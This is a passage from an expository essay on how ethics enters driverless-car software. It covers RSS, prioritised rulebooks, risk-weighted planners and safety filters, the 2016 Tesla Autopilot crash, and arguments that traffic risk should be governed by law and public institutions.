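The formula is only useful with a rule for what to do when the gap becomes too small. The rear car may accelerate at no more than a for ρ seconds, and then it must brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved by induction that a car that follows this rule never hits the car in front, provided the front car never brakes harder than b_max or rolls backwards. A collision can only happen while the gap is unsafe, and the required response always ends the unsafe period without a collision. They extended the argument to lane changes and junctions, and concluded that there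 would be no accidents if all road users followed the rules and the assumptions held. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) checked the part about following distance with a theorem prover, a program that verifies each step of a proof.

RSS is meant to ensure that the car never causes an accident, though it may still be in one. In an example from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, a pedestrian waits at a red light while a car approaches on green. The car has priority, so it may drive at normal speed, and under RSS it is not responsible if the pedestrian steps out when it is too close to stop. In a typical residential street the pedestrian has priority, and the car must be able to stop before reaching her. Making the car slow down for a child at the kerb regardless of who has priority would require changing the rules, not just the numbers in them.

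The proofs also assume that the car's measurements are correct. *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (2020) pointed out that RSS assumes the perception software detects every road user and nothing in the system malfunctions. Intel, which then owned Mobileye, was using RSS in a test fleet of driverless cars by 2019, according to *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019). The same paper warned that variable conditions make it hard to guarantee safety without making the car too cautious, and that a change in the surroundings can create danger even when every vehicle has followed the rules.

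### Rules in order of priority

Drivers sometimes have to break one rule to obey another. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) described how the driverless car company nuTonomy dealt with this. Its engineers wrote each rule as a function that gives every possible outcome a number, with zero for full compliance and higher numbers for worse violations. A rule for a speed limit of 45 km/h could multiply the time the car spends above the limit by how far over the limit it goes. A car that has to speed for a more important reason therefore does so as briefly and as little as possible.

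A rulebook is a set of such rules in order of priority. Outcome A is at least as good as outcome B if, for every rule that A violates more than B does, there is a higher-priority rule that A violates less. The order may be partial, so engineers can leave two rules unranked against each other.

Suppose a vehicle has stopped in the car's lane. The car can wait, squeeze past inside the lane, or cross the lane line and pass with more room. A 1 in the table marks a violation.

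| Path | Blocked by the vehicle | Crosses the lane line | Too close to the vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Squeeze past in the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cross the line | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The rule against being blocked ranks highest, so passing the stopped vehicle either way is preferred to waiting behind it. If nobody has ranked lane keeping against clearance, the rulebook does not determine which way the car should pass. A developer can leave the choice to the planner or add a ranking. Censi and colleagues tried both rankings with the planner of their research car, a Renault Zoe. The planned path crossed the line when clearance ranked higher, but stayed in the lane and passed closer to the stopped vehicle when lane keeping ranked higher.

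A rulebook needs no exchange rate like W in the van example between rules of different rank, because no saving of time can make up for breaking a higher rule. But this strictness causes problems. If clearance ranks above lane keeping and the required clearance is one metre, a path that passes at 99 centimetres ranks below one that crosses the line, however far it crosses. Small risks are a bigger problem. There is nearly always some chance that a person is standing behind a parked van, so if any risk to pedestrians outranked any delay, the car would crawl down every street with parked vans. To prevent this, engineers would again have to choose a number, in this case a threshold below which a risk doesn't count.

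The order of the rules can also decide who gets hit. In another experiment, Censi and colleagues made the planner suddenly register two vehicles about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both moving slowly towards the car. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and could not stop in time. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the planned path swerved into the opposite lane, which left more distance for braking and lowered the speed of the crash. When the rulebook ranked collisions that were the car's own fault as worse than those caused by others, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving the wrong way, at a higher speed. Censi and colleagues presented these rules as illustrations, not the company's exact rules, but anyone writing a real rulebook would also have to decide whether avoiding fault matters more than reducing the speed of a crash.

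The rulebooks in nuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules, for cars that drove themselves within a limited area. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals. They also thought that some values, such as how much room to leave beside an obstacle, could come from data on local driving. They put human safety first but considered the order of the other groups of rules open to discussion. They thought engineers should not choose the priorities that concern safety and liability, and wanted national or global regulations to set them after public debate.

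### Costs and constraints

A planner can treat a moral consideration as a cost, which it weighs against other costs, or as a constraint, which it must satisfy. In *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, the Stanford engineers Gerdes and Thornton compared costs to consequentialism, which judges an action by its results, and constraints to deontological ethics, in which some duties hold whatever the results. They thought neither framework alone was enough for a car.

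With a constraint, the planner looks for the action u that has the lowest cost J(u) among those that satisfy

g(u) ≤ 0

where g(u) might be how far the car would cross a lane line. But if a child has fallen into the lane and there is no time to stop, the planner may have no action that both avoids the child and stays behind the line. Engineers commonly handle this by allowing a violation of size s, which cannot be negative, and charging for it. The planner then minimises

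J(u) + k s, with g(u) ≤ s

If k is very large, the car crosses the line only when it has hardly any alternative, but if k is small, it crosses whenever doing so saves a little time. The same code can therefore express something close to a duty or a mild preference.

Gerdes and Thornton argued against making all traffic laws hard constraints, because drivers weigh most of them against other goals and sometimes break them. They found the idea of a robot systematically bending the law somewhat unsettling, but noted that Google had already programmed its cars to exceed the speed limit when the operator told them to. Gerdes later worked with Ford, whose policy is to always follow the law. He argued in Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self Driving Cars* that traffic laws and the way courts interpret them already contain the answer to dilemmas such as a bicycle suddenly entering the car's lane.

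In *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations*, Thornton (2018) used an experimental vehicle to test speed control for a pedestrian crossing. Her software chose how much to accelerate or brake by solving a partially observed Markov decision process, the kind of model Roff discussed. The tests took place on a closed course, where only people who had agreed to take part could step out in front of the vehicle.

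### Distributing risk among road users

In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) of the Technical University of Munich present a planner that calculates the risk to each person separately. They intended it for ordinary driving as well as emergencies. For each candidate path and each road user, the planner multiplies the probability of a collision, taken from the prediction software, by the harm the collision would do.

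Harm runs from 0 to 1 and depends mainly on how much a collision would change a person's speed:

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

Here m_A and m_B are the masses of the two parties, v_A and v_B are their speeds, and α is the angle between their directions. If a 1,500-kilogram car travelling at 10 metres per second hits a stationary cyclist who weighs 90 kilograms with the bicycle, the cyclist's speed changes by 9.4 metres per second and the car's by 0.6. A statistical curve fitted to US crash records then converts Δv and the area of impact into a probability of serious injury. The curve for protected road users, such as people in cars, differs from the one for unprotected users, such as pedestrians. The formula leaves out age, sex and property damage, and Geisslinger and colleagues chose not to rank death against a lifelong disability.

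The planner first rejects paths whose risk exceeds a maximum acceptable level, such as one that makes a risky pass around a cyclist when the car could stay behind. This maximum cannot be zero, or the car would never move. If no path meets the requirements, the planner drops comfort and travel time from the calculation and considers only risk. Goodall had described a similar combination in radiation protection, which limits each person's dose and also tries to reduce overall exposure.

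Among the acceptable paths, the planner adds the costs of comfort and travel time to a cost of risk:

J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

J_B is the average risk per road user, J_E is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users, and J_M depends on the greatest harm anyone could suffer. J_R is a discount for risks to people who are responsible for the danger. The weights w set how much each principle counts.

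The principles can lead to different choices even in a simple case. Suppose path A gives a cyclist an expected harm of 0.004 and the passenger 0.001, while path B gives each of them 0.003. A planner that minimises total harm picks A, with a total of 0.005 against 0.006. A planner that minimises the greatest individual expected harm picks B, with a maximum of 0.003 against 0.004. If a planner uses only J_B and J_E, the weighted sum is 0.0025 w_B + 0.003 w_E for A and 0.003 w_B for B. It therefore switches from A to B when the weight on equality exceeds one sixth of the weight on average risk.

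Even "protect the worst-off" can be coded in more than one way. Geisslinger and colleagues based J_M on the severity of the worst possible injury, regardless of its probability. Suppose the cyclist's 0.004 on path A is a 1 per cent chance of a harm of 0.4, her 0.003 on path B is a 0.5 per cent chance of a harm of 0.6, and the passenger risks only minor injuries on either path. Then J_M is lower for A, but the largest expected harm is lower for B. An engineer who wants to put the worst-off first still has to decide whether that means the person with the greatest expected harm or the one with the worst possible injury.

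The discount for responsibility is probably the most contestable part. The software calculates the area that each road user could physically and legally reach. If a collision would happen outside this area, for example because a pedestrian runs across against a red light, the planner may give less weight to the risk to that person, but never zero weight. It also slightly discounts the risk to drivers of motor vehicles because their vehicles bring more danger into traffic. Geisslinger and colleagues wanted to discourage people from stepping in front of driverless cars, knowing that the cars will stop. They acknowledged that a careless pedestrian is different from one running for her life, and that the software may not be able to tell them apart.

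The researchers compared three planners in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded from real traffic and others written to be dangerous. One ignored risk, the second considered only the risk to the driverless car, and the third used the ethical cost function with equal weights. Among the 100 highest risk values for each group, the driverless car's risk was about the same with the third planner as with the second, but the risk to other road users was considerably lower, especially for pedestrians and cyclists.

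This result is weaker than it sounds because the ethical planner was built to reduce the same risk values that the comparison used. Injuries in the simulated crashes are a more independent test. On that measure, the ethical and selfish planners did about equally well for other road users overall, though there were few crashes to compare. Because the simulated road users followed fixed paths and never reacted to the car, Geisslinger and colleagues left the responsibility principle out of the tests. They published the code but reported no road trials, and they left the weights and the maximum acceptable risk to be set by a future social consensus. *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network* (2023) modified the planner, partly by changing how it predicts other road users' paths.

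### Networks that learn to drive

Many developers now replace much of the hand-written planning with an end-to-end system, a single neural network that runs from sensor readings to a path or to steering and braking commands. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) gives as one reason that traffic produces more rare situations than engineers could ever write rules for. The simplest way to train such a network is imitation. For a recorded moment of human driving, the network proposes a path, and the training software measures how far it is from the path that the human took. It then adjusts the network's internal numbers slightly to reduce the error

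E = Σ |f(x_t) − y_t|²

where x_t is what the sensors recorded at time t, f(x_t) is the network's path and y_t is the driver's. After a very large number of such corrections, the network can drive in places that it has never seen. No engineer wrote down how much room to leave a cyclist, so the distance comes from the drivers in the recordings.

The imitation error does not distinguish dangerous mistakes from harmless ones. If the human driver passed a cyclist with one metre to spare, a path one metre further away and a path that touches the cyclist have the same error. *DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains the network on similarity to human driving combined with rule-based safety scores, so that it favours paths that are safe as well as human-like.

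Other researchers use rules as a training reward, a number that rises when the network drives well. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) describes a reward with one part for obeying symbolic traffic rules and another for staying close to expert driving. Most of the rules require the car to slow down for hazards, pedestrians or vehicles ahead. Training with this reward improved compliance and reduced errors in throttle and steering, though keeping a safe distance remained difficult. Designers have to decide how much weight to give obeying the rules relative to driving like an expert, which is the same kind of choice as setting k.

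Some researchers try to avoid setting the numbers in safety rules by hand. *Data-Driven Risk Fields for Safer End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses rules only to say which of two situations is riskier. The network learns this order rather than the rules' exact scores, which depend on coefficients and thresholds that someone has chosen. *SafeCast* (2025) builds RSS into a network that forecasts traffic. It fixes the response time at 0.8 seconds for highways but estimates acceleration and braking limits from the recorded movements of other vehicles. This makes the forecasts more realistic, but it bases the braking expected of a driver on how hard drivers there usually brake, and a regulator might reasonably want a different standard.

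A network can also learn without copying people. *DriveZero* (2026) reports a planner trained by trial and error in simulated traffic, using recorded drives only for starting scenes and destinations. Its developers then ran the planner in a small fleet on a crowded city road. They presented this as a demonstration, and it gives little evidence of how often the planner would crash over millions of miles. Without human driving to imitate, the planner depends even more on the reward to define how it should drive, so anything its designers forget to reward or penalise may be missing from the car's behaviour.

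Engineers can also keep explicit rules outside the network, as a filter between its output and the car. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) describes a filter that turns each rule into a limit on throttle, brake or steering. If the network's command is within the limits, the car carries it out. Otherwise the filter substitutes the closest safe command. For example, if the network calls for 40 per cent throttle and the rules allow at most 10 per cent, the car gets 10 per cent. The paper reports a 15 per cent rise in task success without retraining the network. However, the filter relies on the driving model for information about the scene, so it may not help with a pedestrian the model has missed.

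RSS can work in a similar way, as a switch between two controllers. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) analyses a design in which a complex planner that nobody has proved safe drives as long as the gap satisfies the RSS condition. When the gap becomes too small, a simple controller takes over and brakes as required, and the planner regains control once the gap is comfortably safe. This lets engineers replace or retrain the planner without proving anything new about it.

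A strict safety filter may brake so often that the car becomes useless, while a lax one may intervene too late. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) proposes adjusting the filter's strictness to how confident the driving network is. In early experiments with F1TENTH racers, model cars about a tenth of full size, the adjustable filter matched the lap times of the most permissive fixed filter inside the operational design domain. Outside that domain, it was as safe as the strictest one. The researchers said broader tests were needed to confirm these results. The method also depends on a trustworthy confidence score, because a network that is confident but wrong would loosen the filter when it should be strict.

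## The case for ethics as an assemblage of people, institutions and infrastructure

Even a strict safety filter depends on how well people trained the perception software, and Maya Indira Ganesh built her case on this kind of dependence. In *Accident Tourist* (2017), her essay for The Society Pages, she imagined arriving at the scene of a driverless car crash and drawing maps to understand what had happened. The maps would have to cover people, companies, standards and roads as well as code. She expanded the argument in the article *Entanglement* (2017), her doctoral dissertation, *The ethical apparatus* (2021), and her book *Auto-Correct* (2025).

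### A death on a Florida highway

Ganesh's main example was the crash that killed Joshua Brown near Williston, Florida, in May 2016. Jack Stilgoe of University College London described it from official records in *Machine learning, social learning and the governance of self-driving cars*. On a clear, dry afternoon, a truck crossed a divided highway in front of Brown's Tesla Model S. Brown was using Autopilot, which steers and controls the car's speed while the driver keeps watch, so the car was not fully driverless. Neither he nor the software braked. The car hit the trailer at 74 miles an hour, passed underneath and lost its roof.

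According to Ganesh, the computer vision software misclassified the white side of the trailer as sky, and Brown misunderstood what "autopilot" meant. She asked how these two failures were related, and what kind of ethics could address a crash that came from both. A better ranking of victims in the planner would not have helped Brown, because the car never detected the truck.

Parts of her account are wrong or unproven. She called Brown a test driver, but he was a Tesla owner and enthusiast. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, could not determine why the car failed to detect the truck. One of its staff said in 2017 that the data showed only that the car had not detected it. The mistake about the sky is therefore a conjecture.

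The official records still support her wider point, because they include causes she left out. Stilgoe reports that the Florida police blamed the truck driver for failing to give way. Brown was driving nine miles an hour over the speed limit. He had Autopilot on for all but two and a half minutes of a 40-minute journey, and kept his hands off the wheel for 37 minutes. Tesla said the system frequently checked for hands on the wheel, yet Brown once went six minutes without touching it. The NTSB calculated that he would have had at least ten seconds to react if he had seen the truck.

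Tesla's managers and engineers had also made choices that mattered. They chose the name Autopilot, which the German transport minister later asked them to change. They decided how long a driver could ignore the wheel and released the system as a "public beta", an unfinished version for customers to try. Other carmakers chose differently. David Caldwell of Cadillac, explaining why the company had delayed a similar feature, said it would not beta-test with customers.

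Ganesh wanted a way to hold all these people to account. She distinguished responsibility, which requires intention and so applies only to humans, from accountability, which can cover a wide network of people, organisations and machines. Critics worry that spreading accountability across such a network leaves nobody to blame.

### Accidents with many causes

Historians and sociologists had already studied this problem in aviation and space flight. According to Ganesh, the historian Peter Galison found that people who explain aircraft accidents waver between blaming humans and blaming technology. They trace the causes to one critical action, such as a pilot's mistake, but also to working relationships and organisational culture. Another historian, Alexander Brown, wrote of the desire for a "single point of culpability", which Ganesh thought investigators never reach.

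Ganesh also drew on the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, after seals called O-rings failed in the cold. Ganesh wrote that people at NASA had known of this danger for over a year. Vaughan found a slow loosening of engineers' and managers' standards for acceptable risk rather than blatant corruption, while official language and procedures made the warnings seem less serious. She called this the normalisation of deviance.

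The same thing could happen at a driverless car company. Suppose a taxi passes half a metre from a pedestrian without touching her, and a manager decides that this distance is acceptable. The next review starts from there. After a few more reviews, the minimum clearance in the code may be far below what anyone would have approved at the start. An inspector could read the number in the code but could not tell from it how the company's standards had slipped.

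Calling a car's behaviour "emergent" means more than that crashes have many causes, which few engineers would deny. Some invented figures show the difference. Suppose a car with a system like Autopilot misses one crossing truck in 10,000, and an attentive driver overlooks one in 100. If these failures are independent, both miss the same truck once in a million crossings. But drivers who have seen the car cope for months may stop looking and overlook half the trucks. Both then miss one truck in 20,000, which is 50 times worse, although nobody has changed the software. Even a detector ten times better would only reduce this to one in 200,000.

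In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how companies install automatic controls because they work better than a human operator, then ask the operator to check that they are working. Ganesh adapted this into an "irony of autonomy", in which people whom engineers regard as poor drivers must be ready to take over when the software fails. If they are too slow, they may die or take the blame for a system they could barely control. Simulator studies cited by Stilgoe suggest that distracted people can need 40 seconds to regain full control of a car.

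The extra risk in the example is emergent in the modest sense that it comes from the combination of car and driver, and engineers would not find it by testing the detector and attentive drivers separately. But once they knew how drivers behave, they could calculate the risk and write a rule to reduce it, for instance by making the car slow down when the driver looks away. This kind of emergence is therefore a reason to study people along with software, without giving up on rules.

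### Where the idea comes from

Ganesh took her positive account of ethics from Mike Ananny, a communication scholar who wrote about the ethics of algorithms in 2016. In a passage that Ganesh quotes, he argues that technology ethics emerges from institutional codes, professional cultures, technical capabilities, social practices and individual decisions. He calls ethical inquiry "a complex social and cultural achievement" rather than a test to pass. On this account, whether a car is ethical depends on what people do, not on whether the car gives the right answer in a dilemma. They have to anticipate how the car's design, use and interpretation will affect one another, and find ways to hold these interactions accountable. Ananny adds that they must do this "in light of an ethical framework", but he does not say in that passage where the framework comes from.

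The word "assemblage" predates Ganesh's two 2017 texts, neither of which defines it or cites the philosophers who made it famous. Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari used the French word *agencement* for arrangements of bodies, tools and language. Manuel DeLanda turned this into a more systematic theory in *A New Philosophy of Society* (2006). The parts of an assemblage keep their own identity, so people can move a part from one assemblage to another, where it may have different effects.

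The taxi approaching the parked van illustrates DeLanda's idea, because the danger depends on both the taxi's software and how the city manages the kerb. If W, the planner's penalty for hitting a pedestrian, is set too low, the taxi keeps its speed and endangers anyone behind the van. In a city that keeps the kerb clear near crossings, the same software would detect the pedestrian early and could stop the taxi in time.

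Bruno Latour, a French sociologist, used a speed bump to explain how people delegate to objects some of the moral work they would otherwise leave to conscience or the police. A sign near a school depends on drivers caring about the pupils or fearing a fine. A speed bump also slows drivers who do neither, because they want to protect their suspension.

Latour's example of the speed bump supports the assemblage view, because part of what makes the driving safe is in the road. It also counts against the view that software cannot carry out a moral instruction. If a speed bump can carry one out without understanding anything, so can planning software that slows the car beside parked vans.

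Ganesh's account of driving draws on the sociologist John Urry, who treated automobility as a system. In *What Is an Autonomous Vehicle?*, the opening chapter of *Auto-Correct*, she includes city planning, public transport, energy, engineering and insurance in this system. She also mentions Dant's idea of the "driver-car assemblage". If driving already depends on all these things, a company that replaces the driver with software changes one part of the system and still depends on the rest. Ganesh thinks people miss this because they imagine a robot in the driver's seat making moral decisions by itself. She describes the driverless car as an ordinary car, an imagined robot and a data infrastructure of sensors, maps and cloud services, all at once.

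### Ethics as statistics

In her dissertation, Ganesh used "apparatus" more than "assemblage". She took the term partly from the philosopher Michel Foucault, who used it for a mixed group of institutions, laws, buildings and scientific claims through which power works and some statements come to count as knowledge. She also drew on Karen Barad, a physicist and philosopher who argues that measuring devices help produce what they measure.

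Barad's idea suggests a criticism of the Moral Machine. Players who had never ranked an athlete against an old man had to do so to finish the game, so the researchers may have recorded preferences that didn't exist before they asked. Ganesh makes the broader claim that such projects change what people mean by ethics, from reasoning about values to following a statistical pattern in a large set of answers.

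*Entanglement* discusses similar proposals. The machine ethics researchers Rzepka and Araki suggested that a machine could search the web for opinions and usual behaviour and follow the majority, since "imitating millions, not a few" might be safer. Vikram Bhargava and Tae Wan Kim proposed that designers who are unsure which moral theory is right could assign numbers to the possible outcomes and use them to calculate the best choice.

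A common way to choose an action when unsure which ethical theory is right is to multiply how bad each theory rates the action by one's confidence in that theory, then add the results. Suppose a designer is 60 per cent confident in a theory that rates swerving at 10 and staying in the lane at 4, and 40 per cent confident in another that rates them at 2 and 20. Swerving scores 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8, and staying scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 20 = 10.4. The car swerves, although the designer thinks swerving is probably the worse action, because staying would be so bad if the less likely theory were true. The calculation assumes that a 10 means the same amount of wrong in both theories.

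Ganesh objected that these methods make ethics a matter of one agent's morality and leave out organisations and laws. Crowdsourced answers also bring in people's mistakes, prejudices and local habits. Her book describes *Ethical Things*, an artwork by Simone Rebaudengo and Matthieu Cherubini in which an electric fan must choose which of two people to cool, using data such as their weight, religion and education. When it cannot decide, it sends the question to a paid worker online. One worker chose the heavier person, saying that fat people sweat more. Like most visitors to the Moral Machine, the worker had no stake in the answer.

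The French theorist Grégoire Chamayou uses the word "necro-ethics" for an ethics about killing well rather than living well. Ganesh applied it to the Moral Machine in The Good Robot's podcast interview *Maya Indira Ganesh on the Myth of Autonomy* (2021), but said she was not claiming that the millions of answers would determine how anyone designs driverless cars. The engineers and philosophers she interviewed for her research regarded the dilemmas as prompts for thinking, not as instructions.

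Her claim therefore applies better to the research that treats the website's answers as votes than to the cars on the road. Statistics can also serve an ethical purpose, because an engineer who wants to protect hidden pedestrians has to estimate how often people step out from behind vans.

### From governing the car to governing the street

Ganesh also warns that proposals to govern the car through computation are turning into computational governance of the world around it. A driverless car can respond only to what its software can represent, so people have to make the street legible to it. Workers label objects in images so that networks can learn to recognise them. Internet users may do the same unpaid when they pick out street lights to prove they are human. These people decide what counts as a cyclist or a crossing, usually without knowing which car will use their answers.

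Companies can also adapt people to the machine. Some measure the attention of drivers who supervise automated cars. In *Irony is an opportunity for ambivalence*, a 2025 interview with Dmitry Muravyov of TU Delft, Ganesh recalled that Andrew Ng of the technology company Baidu had asked the public to be considerate towards cars that were still learning. She compared this to early US jaywalking laws, which blamed pedestrians for getting in the way of cars. She also compares driverless cars to her Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner that cannot cope with the layout and floors of her 1920s flat in Berlin. In her comparison, both work when their surroundings change to suit their limits, for example when a city adapts its streets.

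The comparison with jaywalking weakens Ganesh's claim about computation. Lawmakers rearranged streets for cars long before cars had computers, so the cause may be the power of carmakers more than any feature of software. Some adaptations are also good for people. A camera that noticed when a driver stopped watching the road might have saved Brown's life. Ganesh would need a standard for telling a protective camera from an oppressive one, based on what the camera does, who benefits and whether drivers had a say.

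### Learning from crashes and rejecting the trolley frame

Stilgoe makes a more specific recommendation, that companies share data. He studies social learning, the way a society and its institutions make sense of something new. After a crash, he wants to know who is learning, what they are learning and how. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has said that when one of the company's cars learns something, they all learn it. But other carmakers, regulators and pedestrians do not automatically learn it too, which Stilgoe calls a privatisation of learning.

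He contrasts this with aviation. The NTSB looks for the probable cause of every US air accident, and the sociologist Charles Perrow thought that no other high-risk system was so well placed to pursue safety. Issues in Science and Technology's *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars* notes that 2017 was the first year since the start of the jet age in which nobody died in a commercial passenger jet crash. Better aircraft, training and air traffic control also contributed, so the record does not show how much investigations achieved on their own, but it does suggest that people can learn a great deal from accidents even when the causes are complicated.

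Stilgoe also argues that "autonomous" is the wrong word for these cars, because people choose their goals, build them, govern them and use them. Citing Latour, he adds that a technology can lead to futures nobody intended, so it is more than a means to an end people had already chosen. Designers who set out to prevent crashes may also change how much people drive, where they live and who can cross a road easily, and the cost function in a car's planning software covers few of these effects.

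Nassim JafariNaimi, a design scholar, is more openly critical in *Our Bodies in the Trolley's Path* (2018). She rejects the bargain in which the public accepts cars programmed to kill in some emergencies because they will reduce total deaths. In her view, this bargain depends on false choices and ignores the biases and power structures that put some groups in more danger than others. She wants designers to start from care for the people who die on the roads, and to rethink mobility and city design.

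Unlike Ganesh's argument, hers gives priority to the people most at risk. But some trade-offs are still real. Suppose driverless cars could reduce deaths now, while a safer street plan would take 20 years. A city could pursue both, but it would still have to decide whether to allow the cars in the meantime and how they should treat pedestrians.

### Testing the argument

In numbered steps, the argument for the assemblage view looks like this:

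1. A driverless car's behaviour depends on people, organisations, standards and streets as well as software.
2. People make morally important choices at many of these points.
3. The effects of one choice often depend on the others.
4. So nobody can fully explain why the car behaves well or badly from its software alone.
5. So the moral quality of its behaviour belongs to the whole arrangement and not to the software.
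6. So nobody can make the car ethical by programming rules into it.
7. People who want better behaviour should look for places to act throughout the arrangement.

The argument makes one claim about why cars behave as they do (1 to 4) and another about what their ethics consists of (5 and 6), and it ends with practical advice (7). The authors do not all make the same claims.

| Author | Many interacting causes explain the behaviour | The ethics lies in the whole arrangement | People should act beyond the software |
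|---|---|---|---|
| Ganesh | Yes | Suggested in 2017, but later the software is one place among several | Yes, with few specific measures |
| Ananny | Yes | Yes | Yes, by holding the interactions accountable |
| Galison and Vaughan | Yes, for aircraft and spacecraft | Not claimed | Not their main concern |
| Latour | Yes | In part, because objects take on moral tasks | Not his main concern |
| Stilgoe | Yes | Not his main concern | Yes, by sharing data and learning in public |
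| JafariNaimi | Yes | In part, because dilemmas leave out unequal power | Yes, by rethinking mobility and cities |

The explanatory claim is well supported. Brown's death involved the truck driver, Brown himself, the detection software and Tesla's decisions about warnings. Ganesh adds that software teams work on separate modules, which makes it hard to isolate an "ethical algorithm" or give one engineer responsibility for ethics. An engineer who trains a classifier, for example, may never work on the planner that uses its results.

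Many things affect a car's behaviour, but that does not show that its ethics lies outside the software. Chemists, regulators, pharmacists and nurses all affect whether a patient gets a safe dose of medicine. Somebody can still write down a maximum dose, and that number can be right or wrong. If a pharmacist mislabels the bottle, the patient may come to harm even though the maximum was correct. Similarly, an engineer can set a good minimum distance from cyclists, and the car can still hit one because its sensors were dirty.

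A supporter could fill the gap by adding that ethical behaviour consists in people distributing risk fairly and answering to those they endanger, which is close to Ananny's idea of a social achievement. This is a plausible account of what makes a company or a city ethical, but a less plausible account of what makes a single manoeuvre ethical. A car that passes 20 centimetres from a cyclist at high speed endangers her however well its makers consulted the public. People can reasonably judge both the manoeuvre and the organisation behind it.

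If the ethics does belong to the whole arrangement, programming may still be useful, but rules in the software are not enough by themselves. Goodall's plan already included this assumption.

Ganesh's later work supports the weaker conclusion. In *What Is an Autonomous Vehicle?* she asks whether values should enter through technology companies, the artefact, its data, or laws and audits, and answers, "Clearly, it must happen at all these levels." She told Muravyov that ethics "can't just live inside machines". She accepted that machine ethics works at small scales, but not for complex systems like driverless cars in cities. She agreed with his suggestion that machine ethics could be useful under another name, and said that people should discuss which values, such as efficiency or profit, drive their societies.

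These arguments give little help to an engineer who has to set W before the next software release. Ganesh says in both the dissertation and the book that she is not proposing an ethical framework for the car's decisions. Her best reply is that W may be the wrong place to start, because a city could move the van and prevent the problem. That is good advice for the city, but vans will still stop illegally, and the planner will need some rule for passing them.

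The lack of a framework also makes it hard to tell good arrangements from bad ones. A city in which fast traffic regularly kills pedestrians is as much an assemblage as one in which everyone gets home safely. To prefer the safer city, a supporter needs a value from outside the assemblage view, such as JafariNaimi's concern for the vulnerable or Goodall's rule that injury is preferable to death. Ananny seems to accept this when he asks for an ethical framework. Critics can still use the description to identify choices that others had treated as unavoidable. For example, a company may blame a crash on "human error" when its own designers had made inattention likely.

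The practical advice holds whether ethics lies in programmable rules or in the wider assemblage. To prevent another death like Brown's, engineers could improve the detection of trucks or make the car respond sooner when a driver stops paying attention. Tesla could rename Autopilot or block it on highways with cross traffic. Truck owners could fit side barriers to trailers to stop cars sliding underneath, and road authorities could redesign the junction.

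A list like this does not show which measure to choose. In the invented example of the car and its inattentive driver, restoring the driver's attention makes a joint failure 50 times less likely, while a detector ten times better makes it ten times less likely. If the two measures cost the same, the company should start with attention. Planners would need real figures of this kind for each measure, and would need to know its costs, its side effects and who has the power to carry it out. Tesla could change its warnings with a software update, but it could not rebuild a junction or make every truck owner fit barriers.

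## The case for rules set by law and public institutions

People who agree on every fact about a street can still disagree about how to share its risks. A parent may want driverless taxis to drive slowly past every parked van near the school, while a nurse who takes a taxi to work may think the added safety doesn't justify the delays. Both positions are reasonable, and an engineer who sets W, the planner's penalty for hitting a pedestrian, decides between them. Supporters of the public institutions view think the engineer has no authority to make that choice, and want law and public bodies to make it.

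Johannes Himmelreich argued in his 2018 paper on mundane traffic that trolley cases address the problem at the wrong level. Moral philosophy concerns individual conduct, he wrote, whereas political philosophy concerns social arrangements among people who disagree. A planner that passes cyclists closely affects everyone who shares the road with the thousands of cars using it, far more people than one driver with the same habit. A rule on that scale has to be legitimate as well as correct. If a company secretly chose the fairest possible W, pedestrians would still have had no say in it and no way to change it.

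In 2018 Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers behind the Moral Machine, proposed "society in the loop" for automatic systems that affect large groups with conflicting interests. The name adapts "human in the loop", the engineering term for having a person supervise an automatic system and correct its mistakes. Rahwan summed up his proposal as a human in the loop plus a social contract. The groups first settle how to balance their values and who should bear which burdens. Engineers turn the result into specifications, and auditors check the system's behaviour against them. A city might decide, for example, that pedestrians at crossings should face no more risk from driverless taxis than from human drivers, publish the near misses every month, and lower the taxis' permitted speed if near misses rose. The proposal needs a way to turn many opinions into one decision, and different methods can give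 different results.

### Moral and political questions

Rodríguez-Alcázar, Bermejo-Luque and Molina-Pérez, in *Do Automated Vehicles Face Moral Dilemmas?*, went further than Himmelreich, who still presented his proposals as a contribution to ethics. They argued that most questions about how driverless cars should behave are political and not moral. Their theory distinguishes three questions that people can ask about what to do:

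- Prudential: what shall I do, given my own ends?
- Moral: what shall I do, given that other people's interests matter for their own sake?
- Political: what shall we do, given our ends and the means we have?

The theory is called political minimalism because it puts no single political value, such as order or freedom, above all others. Each community ranks its own ends, and a policy is good if it serves those ends.

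A human driver whose brakes fail may ask the prudential question of how to protect herself and her passengers, or the moral question of what is right. A driverless car does not deliberate, and the engineer who writes its software has no family in the back seat to protect. A legislator asks the political question, because she has to deal with a whole class of situations on behalf of a community. In that role, she has to take the public's moral convictions into account as facts about the community, but she need not obey them. The Moral Machine's results could inform her decision without settling it. Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues thought she would learn more from consensus conferences, in which citizens talk to experts and deliberate about the public good.

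The argument from disagreement is hard to dismiss. Even if somebody discovered the correct moral theory and told a parliament how cars should behave under it, other experts would contradict the advice, and the parliament would still have to decide what to do about the disagreement.

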